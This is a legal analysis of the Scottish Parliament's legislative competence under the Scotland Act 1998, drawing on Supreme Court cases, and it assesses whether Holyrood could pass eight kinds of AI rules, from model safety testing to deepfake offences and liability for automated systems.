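The leading case on scope is the UK Supreme Court's *Imperial Tobacco Limited v The Lord Advocate (Scotland)* (2012), the first challenge to a Scottish Act under the specific reservations in Schedule 5. In 2010 the Scottish Parliament had banned shops from displaying tobacco products and banned vending machines that sold them. Imperial Tobacco argued that both bans related to "the sale and supply of goods to consumers" and to "product safety", which are reserved by Sections C7 and C8.

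The court read the first of those phrases as covering only the regulation of sales to consumers within the field of consumer protection, although read literally it covers a ban on selling cigarettes from a machine. It limited "product safety" to matters on which UK ministers can make safety regulations under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, and it linked that reservation to the UK single market. Neither phrase, read this way, covered the tobacco bans, so the court ruled unanimously against the company, which had also lost in both Scottish courts.

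The case matters for AI because the court used an entry's context to narrow the meaning of its words. The same approach would support the middle reading of "Internet services", though no court has decided the point.

When a reservation refers to a statute, judges have to identify the statute's subject matter. In *The Christian Institute and others v The Lord Advocate (Scotland)* (2016), the UK Supreme Court did this for data protection by considering the 1998 Act and the EU Directive as a whole. It concluded that both laws set standards for protecting people's interests in the use of their personal data, and methods of enforcing those standards, that were equivalent across the UK. Because this describes a field rather than listing particular rights, it supports the view that newer data rights also fall within the reservation.

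### Finding the purpose

Under section 29(3), courts decide whether a provision relates to a reserved matter by its purpose, "having regard (among other things) to its effect in all the circumstances". They look well beyond the text to find that purpose. In the UK Supreme Court's *Martin v Her Majesty's Advocate (Scotland)* (2010), usually known as *Martin v Most*, Lord Hope listed evidence that includes reports that led to the bill, the bill's explanatory notes and policy memorandum, and what ministers said in Parliament.

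The tobacco bans show how this works. The bill's policy memorandum, quoted in a related Scottish judgment on the legal database BAILII, said that about 80% of smokers start in their teens and presented the bill as a way to protect young people. The Supreme Court found that Holyrood wanted to make tobacco less visible and less available so that fewer people would smoke. That made the bans public health measures rather than consumer protection, which would have protected buyers from unfair trading by regulating how shops sold cigarettes.

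Lord Kerr explained in *Martin* that a provision's effect matters less than its purpose, since courts look at effects mainly to work out what the legislature was trying to do. But effects still matter, as the Scottish Government found when it planned a second independence referendum. The Lord Advocate asked the UK Supreme Court (2022) whether a draft bill for the vote would relate to two reserved matters: the Union of Scotland and England, and the UK Parliament.

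She put the arguments on both sides. The case for the bill was that its stated aim was only to find out the views of the people of Scotland, and that a vote for independence would not by itself change any law. On that view, the vote's political consequences were speculative and courts should consider only the direct legal effects.

The court disagreed. It said that finding a Scottish provision's purpose is different from interpreting a statute, so judges need not concentrate on the wording. It also held that "effect in all the circumstances" includes practical effects. A lawful referendum would strengthen or weaken the democratic legitimacy of the Union, depending on which side won. The bill therefore related to both reserved matters.

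This ruling makes it harder to avoid a reservation by keeping a scheme advisory. Suppose Holyrood set up an official body to publish safety ratings for AI products sold to the public. The ratings would not bind any company, but shops and buyers might rely on them, and a court could consider that reliance when deciding whether the scheme related to product safety.

### How close the connection must be

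Lord Walker said in *Martin* that "relates to" indicates "more than a loose or consequential connection", and courts have applied this test since. In the referendum case, the Lord Advocate suggested that the connection had to be close and direct, relying on a 2015 judgment about Welsh legislation on asbestos. The court replied that the 2015 judgment had not changed the test.

*Christian Institute* is the most useful example for AI because it concerns public services sharing personal data. The Children and Young People (Scotland) Act 2014 would have given every child in Scotland a "named person", an official who would offer advice and raise concerns with other services. Health boards would provide one for children below school age, and councils for most older children. The Act required public bodies to pass on information they considered likely to be relevant to the named person's role. Four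 charities and three parents argued that these duties related to data protection.

The Supreme Court rejected that argument. It regarded the duties to share information as consequential on the overall purpose of promoting children's wellbeing, not truly distinct from it. The court also relied on the fact that the Data Protection Act 1998 allowed disclosures required by other laws, including Scottish ones, and that the 2014 Act did not permit anyone to share information in breach of other legislation, so UK data protection rules continued to apply.

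Those features make the ruling less favourable to Holyrood than it first appears. It shows that a Scottish law can require public bodies to use personal data for a devolved purpose, but not that Holyrood could set its own standards for protecting the data. The court added that a provision can relate to data protection without modifying the 1998 Act, so a Scottish bill can fall within the reservation even if it leaves that Act unchanged.

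In *Imperial Tobacco*, Lord Hope said that a provision with more than one purpose is outside competence if one of them relates to a reserved matter, unless that purpose is consequential and of no real significance to what the provision seeks to achieve. He did not need to decide the point, but the court repeated it in *Christian Institute*. A rule on hospital AI that aimed equally to improve patient care and to make the software safer for every buyer in the UK would probably be outside competence, even though the first aim is devolved.

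### Scots private and criminal law

Scotland has its own criminal law and its own private law, which covers matters such as contracts, property and compensation for harm. Both are largely devolved, but they apply to reserved subjects as well as devolved ones. For example, if Holyrood changes the general time limit for suing, the change affects claims about workplace safety, which is reserved, as well as claims against a neighbour.

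Under section 29(4), a provision that would otherwise pass the purpose test still counts as relating to reserved matters if it changes private or criminal law "as it applies to reserved matters", unless its purpose is to make the law apply consistently to reserved matters and to everything else. Holyrood can therefore reform a general rule but can't single out a reserved subject for special treatment.

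*Martin v Most* tested this rule. Sean Martin and Ross Miller had separately pleaded guilty to driving while disqualified, an offence under reserved road traffic law. A sheriff, the judge in Scotland's local courts, could at first impose up to six months in prison for this offence without a jury, or twelve months in a jury case. A Scottish Act of 2007 raised the limit without a jury to twelve months for this and many other offences. Martin received twelve months and Miller seven, and both argued that Holyrood had no power to make the change.

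All five judges agreed that the 2007 provision did not relate to road transport. An official review had recommended letting judges sitting without a jury impose longer sentences, so that the lower courts could take on more serious cases. The government expected about 500 to 550 cases a year to move to them. The aim was to ease the pressure on the higher courts, not to punish drivers more severely. Applying the new sentencing limit to both reserved and devolved offences also kept the law consistent and spared prosecutors and sheriffs from having to check which kind each offence was.

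The same reasoning might support a general Scottish rule on who pays when an automated system causes harm. The rule would have a better chance of being upheld if it covered all machines, or all cases where one person relies on another's judgement, rather than only consumer AI products. It would still have to avoid the reservation of product liability, because section 29(4) does not bring a provision within the Parliament's powers if it already relates to a reserved matter.

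### Changes to existing law

Even when a provision has a devolved purpose, Schedule 4 stops it from modifying the law on reserved matters. For rules of Scots private and criminal law, the ban applies only where the rule is "special to a reserved matter". Schedule 4 also allows incidental or consequential changes that go no further than necessary. The 2007 Act used this exception to update references in road traffic legislation when it replaced the district courts with justice of the peace courts.

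The judges in *Martin* split three to two on whether the rule being changed was special to a reserved matter. Lord Hope, Lord Walker and Lord Brown held that the 2007 Act changed a general rule about which procedure could lead to which sentence. The maximum sentence for driving while disqualified was still twelve months, but courts could now impose it without a jury. Lord Rodger and Lord Kerr disagreed. Lord Rodger pointed out that Westminster had deliberately chosen six months as the limit for this offence without a jury. He thought a rule was special to a reserved matter if Westminster had specifically enacted it for that matter.

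His approach is easier to apply. He gave the example of the Companies Act 2006, which is reserved law and sets a two-year time limit for certain claims. On his view, Holyrood could change the general time limits for civil claims but not that one. The majority's approach, which is the law, gives Holyrood more room, but a lawyer has to decide how to describe a rule before knowing whether Holyrood can change it.

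The prohibition on modifying reserved law does not stop Holyrood from adding rules to a market that reserved law already regulates. The tobacco company argued that the Scottish bans modified two sets of UK tobacco safety regulations by creating new offences alongside the existing ones. The Supreme Court disagreed because the bans left those regulations unchanged. Holyrood could probably add conditions to a public body's use of an AI tool in the same way, without changing the UK rules on selling that tool.

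### Westminster's power to legislate

Schedule 4 also protects section 28(7), which preserves Westminster's power to make laws for Scotland. The reach of this protection became clear after Holyrood unanimously passed a bill in March 2021 to bring the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child into Scots law. UK law officers accepted that Holyrood could incorporate the treaty, but they challenged some of the bill's methods, along with a second bill on local self-government, in the UK Supreme Court's *Reference by the Attorney General and the Advocate General for Scotland* (2021).

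One clause told courts to read legislation, including Acts of the UK Parliament on devolved subjects, compatibly with the Convention wherever possible. The drafters copied this duty from the UK's Human Rights Act, under which courts can depart from what Westminster meant. Lord Reed held that only Westminster could impose such a duty on its own Acts, because a Scottish law that required courts to change the meaning of UK Acts would qualify Westminster's power and therefore modify section 28(7).

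Another clause let courts declare that older UK Acts had ceased to be law if they conflicted with the Convention. According to *UNCRC in Scotland*, by the Scottish law firm Brodies, the UK Supreme Court held that this made the validity of UK Acts depend on their compatibility with the Convention. The court also rejected a similar power to declare newer UK Acts incompatible. In all, it found four provisions of the children's rights bill and two of the local government bill outside the Scottish Parliament's competence.

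The Scottish Government's lawyers argued that because Holyrood can directly amend or repeal a UK Act on a devolved subject, it can also authorise courts to alter the Act's effect. Lord Reed accepted the premise but not the conclusion, because Holyrood cannot make the effect of UK Acts depend on decisions by other institutions. The distinction is hard to defend on practical grounds, since repealing an Act affects it more than reinterpreting it does. But the rule is clear for drafters. A Scottish AI law could amend a particular section of a UK Act on the Scottish health service. It could not require courts to read all UK health legislation in line with a set of Scottish AI principles.

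The bill's other fault was its definition of the public authorities that had to comply. The definition was broad enough to include UK authorities acting in reserved areas, according to *Supreme Court judgment* (2021) by Together Scotland, a children's rights alliance. Section 101 of the Scotland Act requires courts to read a Scottish provision as narrowly as necessary to keep it within competence, if such a reading is possible, but the judges found that it was not. A Scottish duty on "public authorities" that use AI would have the same problem unless it specified the bodies and functions it covered.

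### Convention rights

A provision that avoids every reserved matter can still be unlawful if it breaches human rights. The named person scheme did not relate to a reserved matter, but the Supreme Court held that the scheme's information-sharing duties breached Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private and family life. Any interference with that right must be "in accordance with the law", so the rules must be clear enough for people to follow and contain safeguards against arbitrary use.

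The Scottish rules were not clear enough and lacked adequate safeguards. The 2014 Act seemed to require officials to share sensitive information, but data protection law often prevented it, and officials had to read the two together to find out which applied. Public bodies could share health information about a teenager, such as a pregnancy, without the teenager or her parents knowing. Ministers had published draft guidance, but officials only had to "have regard" to it.

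The court described the scheme's aim as legitimate and did not say that the scheme was unlawful in principle. It invited submissions on an order suspending the effect of its decision so that Holyrood could correct the defects. The Scottish Government later tried to correct them, but abandoned the scheme in 2019.

For Scottish rules on AI in public services, this may be a bigger risk than the data protection reservation. These systems often combine records from several bodies to identify people who may need help or pose a risk, which is close to what the named person scheme did. A Scottish law authorising such a system would need to set out when officials may share the data, whom they must tell and how people can object.

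### How the test compares with Canada's

Canadian courts face a similar problem because Canada's constitution lists separate federal and provincial powers that often overlap. They look for a law's "pith and substance", meaning its true nature, and allow it to have incidental effects on subjects assigned to the other level of government. The UK's highest judges developed the doctrine when they heard appeals from Canada and other parts of the Empire, and they applied it within the UK too. In 1937 they upheld a Northern Irish law on milk sales because its substance was public health, although it affected trade with places outside Northern Ireland, which was beyond the Northern Irish parliament's powers.

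Lord Sewel, the minister who took the Scotland Bill through the House of Lords, said in 1998 that the purpose test would give effect to the idea of "pith and substance". The two tests often produce similar results, and the tobacco case in particular resembles the milk case. But the phrase is not in the Scotland Act, and the Supreme Court has warned against treating the two tests as the same. In *Christian Institute*, the Scottish appeal court found that the pith and substance of the 2014 Act was child protection. The UK Supreme Court said this did not settle whether particular provisions related to data protection.

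The difference matters most when a provision has two serious purposes. A Canadian court looks for the dominant one, so a province can regulate for a provincial purpose even if its law also serves a federal one. In Scotland, a significant reserved purpose makes a provision invalid even if a devolved purpose is more important. Schedule 4 can also stop a provision with a wholly devolved purpose from changing reserved law.

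### Can a legislature choose its purpose?

One objection to the purpose test is that governments write most of the evidence. The policy memorandum, the explanatory notes and the minister's speeches all come from people who want the law to survive and whose lawyers know what a court will look for. If the tobacco memorandum had said that the bans would protect buyers from a dangerous product, the company would have had a stronger case against the same bans.

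The referendum case offers some protection against this, since the court looked past the bill's modest stated aim to the effect the vote would have. A provision's content also limits the purposes its sponsors can plausibly claim for it. A tobacco display ban fits a plan to reduce smoking, but a ban on selling unsafe lighters would not become a public health measure just because a minister called it one. The objection seems strongest where the same rule could serve either a devolved or a reserved purpose, which is common with AI. A duty to test a diagnostic tool for errors might be about patient care or product safety, and the court's answer could depend on the documents published with the bill.

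The outcome of the test is also hard to predict, especially under Schedule 4. Lord Hope said that the scheme "may not strike one as a model of clarity", and Lord Brown did not pretend to find the relevant paragraphs easy to follow. Lord Rodger complained that lawyers would now have to work out what the Supreme Court meant by "special to a reserved matter" as well as what Parliament meant, which he called "a new and intriguing mystery".

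The main argument for the purpose test is that most subjects overlap, so Holyrood could do very little if every effect on a reserved matter counted. Anna Poole, writing for the Scottish Constitutional Futures blog, argued that Holyrood's powers would shrink if courts let remote effects put laws outside its competence, and welcomed *Imperial Tobacco* for avoiding this. The judges made a similar point about India in 1947, saying that without such a test much useful legislation would be "stifled at birth". This is a convincing reason to look at purpose, but a weaker defence of Schedule 4, which sets a separate, more technical test and has caused much of the difficulty.

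### How often Scottish laws fail

The known cases suggest that courts rarely strike down Scottish provisions, though there does not seem to be an official count. Holyrood has passed several hundred Acts since 1999. Lord Hope observed in 2010 that almost all devolution cases until then had been about the conduct of criminal prosecutions. The first case to test an Act's competence on grounds other than Convention rights came in 2008 and concerned the same sentencing provision as *Martin*.

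Macpherson and Ross (2012), in *Case Preview*, mention earlier challenges to Acts on fox hunting, asbestos-related disease and minimum alcohol prices. All three Acts survived. Laws that failed in the Supreme Court often failed for reasons unrelated to the list of reserved matters. In 2013 the court found that a provision on farm tenancies breached Convention rights, and in 2016 it found the same of the information-sharing duties. Most of the faults in the two 2021 bills concerned Westminster's power to legislate.

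The low number of failures does not prove that the limits are generous. UKSC Blog's *Case Comment* on *Martin* suggested that there might have been few challenges because Scotland lacked a lively public law culture. Scottish ministers also need their law officers' approval before stating that a bill is within competence, so some doubtful provisions never reach Parliament. One publicly known example is the referendum bill, which the Scottish Government did not introduce after losing in court. Governments can also solve a problem in advance with a section 30 order.

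Courts have struck down at least one provision of a Scottish Act because it related to a reserved matter. In *For Women Scotland v Lord Advocate* (2022), the Court of Session, Scotland's highest civil court, considered an Act that set a target for the number of women on public boards. The Scottish Parliament had relied on an exception to the equal opportunities reservation that covers board membership. The court held that the Act's definition of "woman" went beyond the exception because it altered the characteristics that UK equality law protects. A Scottish law on biased AI in public bodies would rely on another exception to the same reservation, so its drafters would need to use the Equality Act's protected characteristics without altering them.

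## Which AI rules could the Scottish Parliament pass today?

The table applies the legal test to eight possible AI rules, each of a kind that legislatures in other countries have passed or debated. No court has ruled on any of them in Scotland, so the verdicts are inferences from the wording of Schedule 5 and from cases on other subjects. The verdicts on facial recognition and deepfakes are the firmest, because the UK Government has limited its main measures on both to England and Wales, which suggests that it sees them as matters for Holyrood.

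| Rule | Main reservations | Verdict | A version with a better chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Safety tests before the release of a general-purpose AI model | C7, C8, C10, B8 | Probably invalid | Public bodies may use only tested models |
| 2. Conformity checks on AI in products | C8 | Probably invalid | Health boards must test a tool on local patients before using it |
| 3. Public bodies must register and explain automated decisions | B2, B13 | Probably valid | Cover only devolved functions and create no new data rights |
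| 4. Limits on police use of live facial recognition | B2, B8 | Probably valid | Make no special rules for terrorism |
| 5. A crime of making or sharing sexual deepfakes | C10 | Probably valid | Define the crime by what a person does, not by the technology |
| 6. Age limits on companion chatbots | C7, C10 | Doubtful | Rules for schools and children's services |
| 7. Bias audits of hiring software | H1, L2 | Probably invalid | Equality duties on Scottish public bodies |
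| 8. A civil claim for harm caused by AI | C7, C8 | Probably invalid | A general rule on liability for automated systems |

### Safety tests for general-purpose models

A general-purpose AI model can do many kinds of tasks, and companies build these models into chatbots and many other products. Suppose a Scottish Act barred companies from releasing a general-purpose model in Scotland until an independent laboratory had tested it for dangerous abilities.

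The purpose of this rule would depend on the danger the tests were meant to prevent. If they were meant to protect users from harmful advice, the rule would relate to the safety of consumer services (C7) and perhaps of products (C8). If they were meant to stop people from using the model to build weapons, it would relate to national security (B8) and weapons of mass destruction (L3). Either way, a ban on offering the model online would probably engage C10. The closest precedent, *Imperial Tobacco*, works against Holyrood here. The tobacco bans survived because they did not concern whether cigarettes met a safety standard, whereas a testing rule would concern whether a model met one.

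Holyrood's best argument would be that the rule protects the public in general, for example from an AI agent that damages a hospital's computers. Schedule 5 does not reserve public safety as such. The argument would be stronger if the Act covered training and running models at sites in Scotland instead of releasing them, because the reservations covering consumers and online services would then matter less.

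But such an Act would meet another obstacle in H2, the reservation on health and safety at work, which takes its scope from Part I of the UK's main workplace safety statute, passed in 1974. Part I aims partly to protect the public from risks that arise from other people's work, and a company that trained a dangerous model would seem to create such a risk. Holyrood can legislate on most fire safety only because the *Scotland Act 1998* expressly excludes it from H2, which has no similar exclusion for computing. The Act would also achieve little, since companies train the most capable models mainly outside Scotland.

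A purchasing rule has a much better chance. Holyrood could allow Scottish public bodies to use a model only if its developer has published the results of certain tests. The purpose would be to keep public services safe. After the referendum case, a court would also consider the rule's practical effects, and some developers might run the tests just to win Scottish contracts. However, the Scottish public sector is a small customer for these companies, so the rule is unlikely to work as a safety regime for the whole market.

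### AI inside products

The second rule would require an independent body to certify the AI in toys, lifts or medical scanners before anyone could sell them in Scotland. This is the easiest of the eight rules to judge, because C8 reserves product safety, many technical standards and the accreditation of certifying bodies, and it is hard to think of a devolved purpose that would explain the rule. The exceptions to C8 cover food, seeds, pesticides and similar goods, so they would not apply to machines that contain AI.

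Holyrood has more freedom over what hospitals do with such products. Heikkinen points out that developers may have to recalibrate a tool trained on data from elsewhere before it can be used in a particular part of Scotland. An Act could therefore require each health board to test a diagnostic tool on its own patients' scans before adopting it, and to stop using it if it missed too many cancers. The supplier could still sell the tool to anyone. The Act's purpose would be to improve care, which is a devolved matter, and Holyrood legislated in this area in 2023 when it created a Patient Safety Commissioner.

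Banning the supply of any tool that failed the local test could spoil this version by turning a rule about care into one about product safety. Placing the duty on doctors could also spoil it, because G2 reserves the regulation of the health professions, and an Act that required doctors to check every AI result might relate to that. Requiring the health board to arrange the check would be safer. Ministers might not need an Act at all, because they can already give directions to health boards.

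### Explaining decisions by public bodies

A Scottish Act could require public bodies to list their AI systems in a public register and to explain any significant decision that a system makes. The register is the easier part, because B13 reserves public access to information held by public bodies but makes an exception for information held by Scottish authorities. The closest precedent is the Freedom of Information (Scotland) Act 2002, and a register would do a similar job by publishing some information before anyone asked for it. The exception does not cover information that a UK department supplied in confidence, so if a department lent a council a fraud-detection model on those terms, a Scottish Act could not force the council to publish the details.

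The duty to explain decisions is closer to data protection, and a Scottish copy of the UK rights to information and human review would probably relate to B2. To avoid this, Holyrood could write it as an ordinary duty to give reasons. The duty would apply to decisions about companies as well as people, and to decisions where officials followed a system's advice as well as fully automated ones. Its purpose would then be good administration. In *Christian Institute*, the Supreme Court accepted that duties to handle personal data can be consequential on a devolved purpose, which supports this approach.

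This approach has a drawback. Gibson and colleagues note that the UK right to human intervention leaves open how much intervention is enough, so a reviewer who accepts the system's answer without question might satisfy it. Holyrood could not fix this by setting its own standard for the UK right. It could, however, let people appeal against a type of decision, such as the refusal of a council licence, whether a person or a machine made it.

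The Act would also need a more careful definition of the bodies it covers than the 2021 children's rights bill had. Councils, for example, are Scottish bodies, but they process claims for housing benefit, which falls within the social security reservation (F1). That reservation lists decision-making among its illustrations, so a duty to explain an algorithm's decision on housing benefit would probably be invalid, even though the same duty would be valid for decisions on the disability benefits that Scotland now runs. The simplest solution is to limit the duty to devolved functions.

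### Police use of live facial recognition

Live facial recognition compares the faces of people passing a camera with a list of people the police are looking for. Police Scotland, the national force, had not used it by September 2026 (O'Sullivan 2026, *Scotland's biometrics commissioner renews call for legislation*). In October the chief constable, Jo Farrell, told a conference that using it against football disorder was under "active consideration" (O'Sullivan 2026, *Live facial recognition under ‘active consideration’ for football disorder*).

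Suppose Holyrood passed an Act that allowed police to use live facial recognition only for serious crime and missing people, required a judge's approval for each use, and made police delete the faces of passers-by who were not on the watchlist. The Act's purpose would be to control policing and protect privacy. Holyrood has legislated for similar purposes before. The Regulation of Investigatory Powers (Scotland) Act 2000 governs covert surveillance by Scottish police, and the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner Act 2020 created an independent commissioner to oversee how police use fingerprints, DNA and images. The UK law officers did not ask the courts to rule on whether either bill was within Holyrood's powers.

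The duty to delete faces comes closest to data protection, but Scottish legislation already limits how long the police may keep fingerprints and DNA. National security needs more care because B8 reserves "special provisions" for dealing with terrorism. An Act that gave the police wider powers against terrorists than against other criminals might breach that reservation. An Act that applied the same powers to serious crime in general would avoid the problem.

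Holyrood has not passed such an Act, apparently for political reasons. Brian Plastow, the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner, has asked ministers for primary legislation similar to the UK Government's plans for England and Wales. Ministers have replied that any use of facial recognition would be an operational matter for Police Scotland, under data protection law, human rights law and the commissioner's code of practice. William Webster, who oversees police biometrics in England and Wales, accepts that this is accurate but called the code "a poor substitute for primary legislation" in O'Sullivan (2026), *Scotland in 'perilous position' over police use of facial recognition tech*. None of them has suggested that Holyrood lacks the power to legislate.

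An Act might also make police use of facial recognition less open to legal challenge. In 2020 the Court of Appeal in England found that South Wales Police had used the technology unlawfully, partly because its rules left officers too much choice about whom to look for and where. Webster has a similar concern about Scotland, that without legislation Police Scotland would itself decide what counts as necessary and proportionate. According to Computer Weekly's *Scottish minister clarifies police facial-recognition approach* (2026), the Scottish Government intends to ensure that any use is lawful before it starts, but that does not commit it to an Act.

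Holyrood's power over other police forces is less certain. Plastow has warned that the British Transport Police and other UK forces can already use the technology, and that he would have no oversight if they did so in Scotland. Since 2016 the rail reservation (E2) has had an exception for the policing of railways, so Holyrood could probably set limits on the British Transport Police at Scottish stations. It could not do the same for the Ministry of Defence Police, because defence is reserved. Prisons are devolved, and *Extending biometrics oversight to prisons in Scotland would strengthen security, says Commissioner* (O'Sullivan, 2026) reports that ministers have agreed to consider adding them to Plastow's remit.

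Private use of facial recognition is harder still for Holyrood to regulate. The UK Government plans a code of practice on the technology for the commercial sector, according to the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner's *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026). Separate Scottish rules for shops would have no devolved public service to attach to, and their main purpose might well be to protect shoppers' personal data, so it seems doubtful that Holyrood could pass them.

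An Act's definition of the technology also matters in practice. Police Scotland wants to try an AI system in Aberdeen that searches recorded CCTV footage for objects. The software can recognise faces, but the force's proposal excludes that function. An Act about live facial recognition would not cover the pilot, but Holyrood could widen the definition without getting any closer to a reserved matter.

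### Sexual deepfakes

A sexual deepfake is a realistic fake sexual image of a real person, now usually made with AI. Sharing one, or threatening to, is already a crime in Scotland because the Abusive Behaviour and Sexual Harm (Scotland) Act 2016 covers images that appear to show someone in an intimate situation. Police recorded 770 offences under the Act's intimate images provision in 2024-25, though most or all of them may have involved real images.

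Making a deepfake of an adult is not yet a specific crime in Scotland. Westminster made it a crime to create one, or to ask someone else to, in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, but only for England and Wales. The Scottish Government's consultation *Improving protections in the justice system for women and girls* proposes similar offences for Scotland. The creation offence would apply to anyone who intentionally makes such an image without the consent of the person shown and without reasonably believing that they consented. The online version, *Protections in the justice system for women and girls*, gave 31 August 2026 as the consultation's closing date.

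These offences are probably valid because their purpose is to protect people from abuse, they form part of Scots criminal law, and they would apply to images made on a home computer as well as through a website. The 2016 Act is the closest precedent. Holyrood cannot make law for other countries, but the offence of requesting an image would cover someone in Scotland who asks a person abroad to make one.

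The Law Society of Scotland, the solicitors' professional body, supports the new offences, according to Scottish Legal News' *Law Society backs ‘future-proofed’ law against deepfake pornography*. It is concerned that the 2016 Act does not cover people who share images for their own gratification. The Act does cover people who are reckless about causing distress, which narrows the gap somewhat. An offence based on consent would close it, because prosecutors would not have to prove a motive. The Society wants MSPs to avoid tying the law to a particular technology. That would also help keep the law within the Parliament's competence, because an offence covering any method of making the image would be harder to describe as a rule about internet services.

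Westminster can also legislate on the same subject. The UK Government has used its Crime and Policing Bill to extend to Scotland an offence of possessing or publishing pornography that shows strangulation. Holyrood can still choose its own penalties. Bailie's (2026) briefing for the Northern Ireland Assembly, *Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill*, reports that only magistrates' courts can try the new English offences, while South Korea allows up to seven years in prison for creating sexual deepfakes.

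In February 2026 the political magazine *Holyrood* reported that ministers also wanted to criminalise "nudify" apps. The offence would cover making, supplying or offering to supply digital tools designed solely or principally to generate intimate images. Its validity is less certain than that of the other offences because it bans a product or online service. But *Imperial Tobacco* supports the offence, which would protect the people in the images, not the buyers of the app, so it is probably valid.

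Holyrood can create the new crimes, but a duty on AI companies to filter out such images would probably be outside its powers, because it would regulate online services directly. The Scottish Government seems to have accepted this, as it plans to ask the UK Government to make the crimes "priority offences" under the Online Safety Act 2023, so that Ofcom can make online services act against them.

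Holyrood's Criminal Justice Committee has also kept to the criminal law. In October 2026 it opened a short inquiry into AI image abuse. Scottish Legal News' *Criminal Justice Committee launches inquiry into deepfakes* reports that the committee does not intend to examine AI, social media regulation or online harms in general.

### Chatbots for children

Companion chatbots play the part of a friend or partner. A Scottish Act might make it an offence to offer one to anyone under 16. Of the eight rules, this is the hardest to classify as devolved or reserved.

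The argument that Holyrood could set an age limit for chatbots rests on *Imperial Tobacco*, in which restrictions on sales to consumers counted as public health measures. The Scottish Act in that case also makes it a crime to sell tobacco to anyone under 18, and the company did not challenge that part. An age limit for chatbots could likewise aim to protect young people's health, and child welfare is devolved. A court that followed this reasoning might well find that the limit did not relate to consumer protection.

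C10 would still be an obstacle. Unlike cigarettes, most companion chatbots are internet services, and the Act would restrict who may use them. Westminster has treated children's safety online as a UK matter, most obviously in the Online Safety Act. B5 also reserves the classification of films and the subject-matter of the Video Recordings Act 1984, which suggests the drafters wanted a single system of age ratings for media, although neither reservation covers chatbots. B2 is relevant too, because companies would need personal data to check users' ages. An age limit seems slightly more likely to fail than to survive, and a rule on the chatbot's design, such as a duty to remind users that it is not human, would have a weaker case.

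A rule on whether schools may use the same chatbot is much safer, because Schedule 5 does not reserve education. Holyrood could ban companion chatbots from classrooms, or allow them only with a teacher present, and could apply the rule to private schools too. The company might lose some customers under a ban, but that would be a consequence of an education policy. If the same Act also required honest advertising of chatbots to parents, that provision would fall under C7, which reserves misleading advertising. A court could strike it out and leave the classroom rule in force.

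### Bias audits of hiring software

Since 2023, New York City has required independent bias audits of some automated hiring tools. A Scottish version covering all employers would probably be invalid. The audit is meant to prevent discrimination, so it falls within the equal opportunities reservation (L2). H1 reserves employment duties and the subject-matter of the Employment Agencies Act 1973, so recruitment firms would be no easier to regulate than employers. It is difficult to describe the rule as having a devolved purpose.

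Holyrood has more room to regulate public bodies' use of AI, but less than the exceptions to the equal opportunities reservation (L2) suggest, because the employment reservation (H1) has no equivalent exceptions. An Act requiring councils to audit their hiring software might fall within the L2 exceptions but still be outside the Parliament's powers under H1. The outcome would depend on whether a court saw the effect on recruitment as a consequence of an equality duty or as a separate purpose of the Act. The closest precedent is *For Women Scotland*.

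Scottish ministers may have a simpler way to make public authorities audit their hiring software. The Equality Act 2010 lets ministers impose specific duties on Scottish public authorities, and their 2012 regulations already require those authorities to publish information on staff recruitment by protected characteristic. Ministers could probably add the audit to those regulations. Because the power comes from a UK Act, they would not need to rely on Holyrood's competence over equality or employment.

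Holyrood could use grants to influence how private firms use AI in hiring, because the list of reserved matters leaves it free to fund businesses and to encourage equal opportunities by means other than regulation. The Scottish Government already attaches conditions on pay and working practices to many of its grants, and it could add a condition that the firm audits its hiring software. The firm could decline the grant, so the condition would not be an employment duty in the ordinary sense. It would not affect firms that do not want public money.

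### Compensation for harm

Someone harmed by an AI system may not know whom to sue. The developer, the company that adapted the model and the organisation that used it can all blame one another, and the victim may not be able to show what went wrong. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), by the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, argues that developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to deployers, who are often less able to prevent the harm.

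Suppose a Scottish Act let anyone injured by an AI system claim compensation from its developer without proving fault. Such claims belong to delict, the Scots law of civil wrongs, which the Scotland Act expressly includes in Scots private law. Scots private law is largely devolved, but C8 reserves product liability and C7 reserves liability for services supplied to consumers. A claim against the developer of a consumer chatbot would fall under at least one of them, so this version of the Act is probably invalid.

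Holyrood would have better prospects with a general rule making any organisation responsible for the mistakes of the automated systems it uses, much as employers are responsible for their staff's mistakes. The rule would apply to a housing association's repairs software, a farmer's robot and a council's risk scores. Under section 29(4) of the Scotland Act 1998, it could also cover reserved subjects if its aim was to make the law apply consistently to reserved and devolved matters. The reservation on consumer services would still be a problem, for example if a customer sued a travel company over its chatbot's advice, so Holyrood might have to leave such claims to UK law.

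The closest precedent is a Scottish Act of 2009 that let people claim damages for certain symptomless conditions caused by asbestos, after the House of Lords had ruled that they could not. Insurers challenged the Act, mainly as a breach of their property rights, and lost in the Supreme Court in 2011. The case shows that Holyrood can create new liabilities that cost large companies money. It only partly supports a similar law on AI, because the insurers did not rely on the reservations for products and services.

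Holyrood has two narrower options. It could change the rules of evidence, which form part of Scots civil and criminal law. Gibson and colleagues describe how English courts came to presume that computer evidence was reliable, and how this contributed to the wrongful prosecution of Post Office branch managers over faults in the Horizon accounting system. Scottish legislation could require an organisation that relies on an AI system's output in a Scottish court to show that the system works. Holyrood could also restrict contract terms that pass liability from developers to their business customers, since the reservation covers only consumer contracts. Suppliers might try to avoid this rule by choosing English law for their contracts, so the Act would have to address that.

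Law reform bodies have so far treated the biggest AI liability questions as ones for the whole of Great Britain or for Westminster. In a joint 2022 report on self-driving vehicles, the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission recommended that the company behind a self-driving system, rather than the person in the driving seat, should be responsible for how it drives. Westminster enacted a similar scheme in the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. A 2018 UK Act already required insurers to pay victims of crashes caused by automated vehicles first and recover the money later. In 2025 the English commission published a discussion paper on AI and the law, which considered gaps in liability, and took on a review of product liability. If that review leads to new rules for AI, applying them in Scotland will require an Act of the UK Parliament.

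### Where the line falls

In general, Holyrood can probably regulate how devolved services use AI and what individuals do with it, but probably not models, products or online services before they reach the user. In several cases where it cannot pass a rule directly, it can achieve part of the same result by changing whom the rule applies to. For example, it cannot certify the diagnostic tool, but it can require hospitals to test it.

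Some cases break the pattern. Holyrood probably cannot make councils explain an algorithm's housing benefit decisions, and its power to make them audit hiring software is doubtful, because these subjects are not devolved even though councils are. The offence of supplying nudify apps may be within Holyrood's powers even though it targets a product, because the harm falls on a third person and preventing abuse is a devolved purpose. General private law may also reach private companies that Holyrood could not regulate directly.

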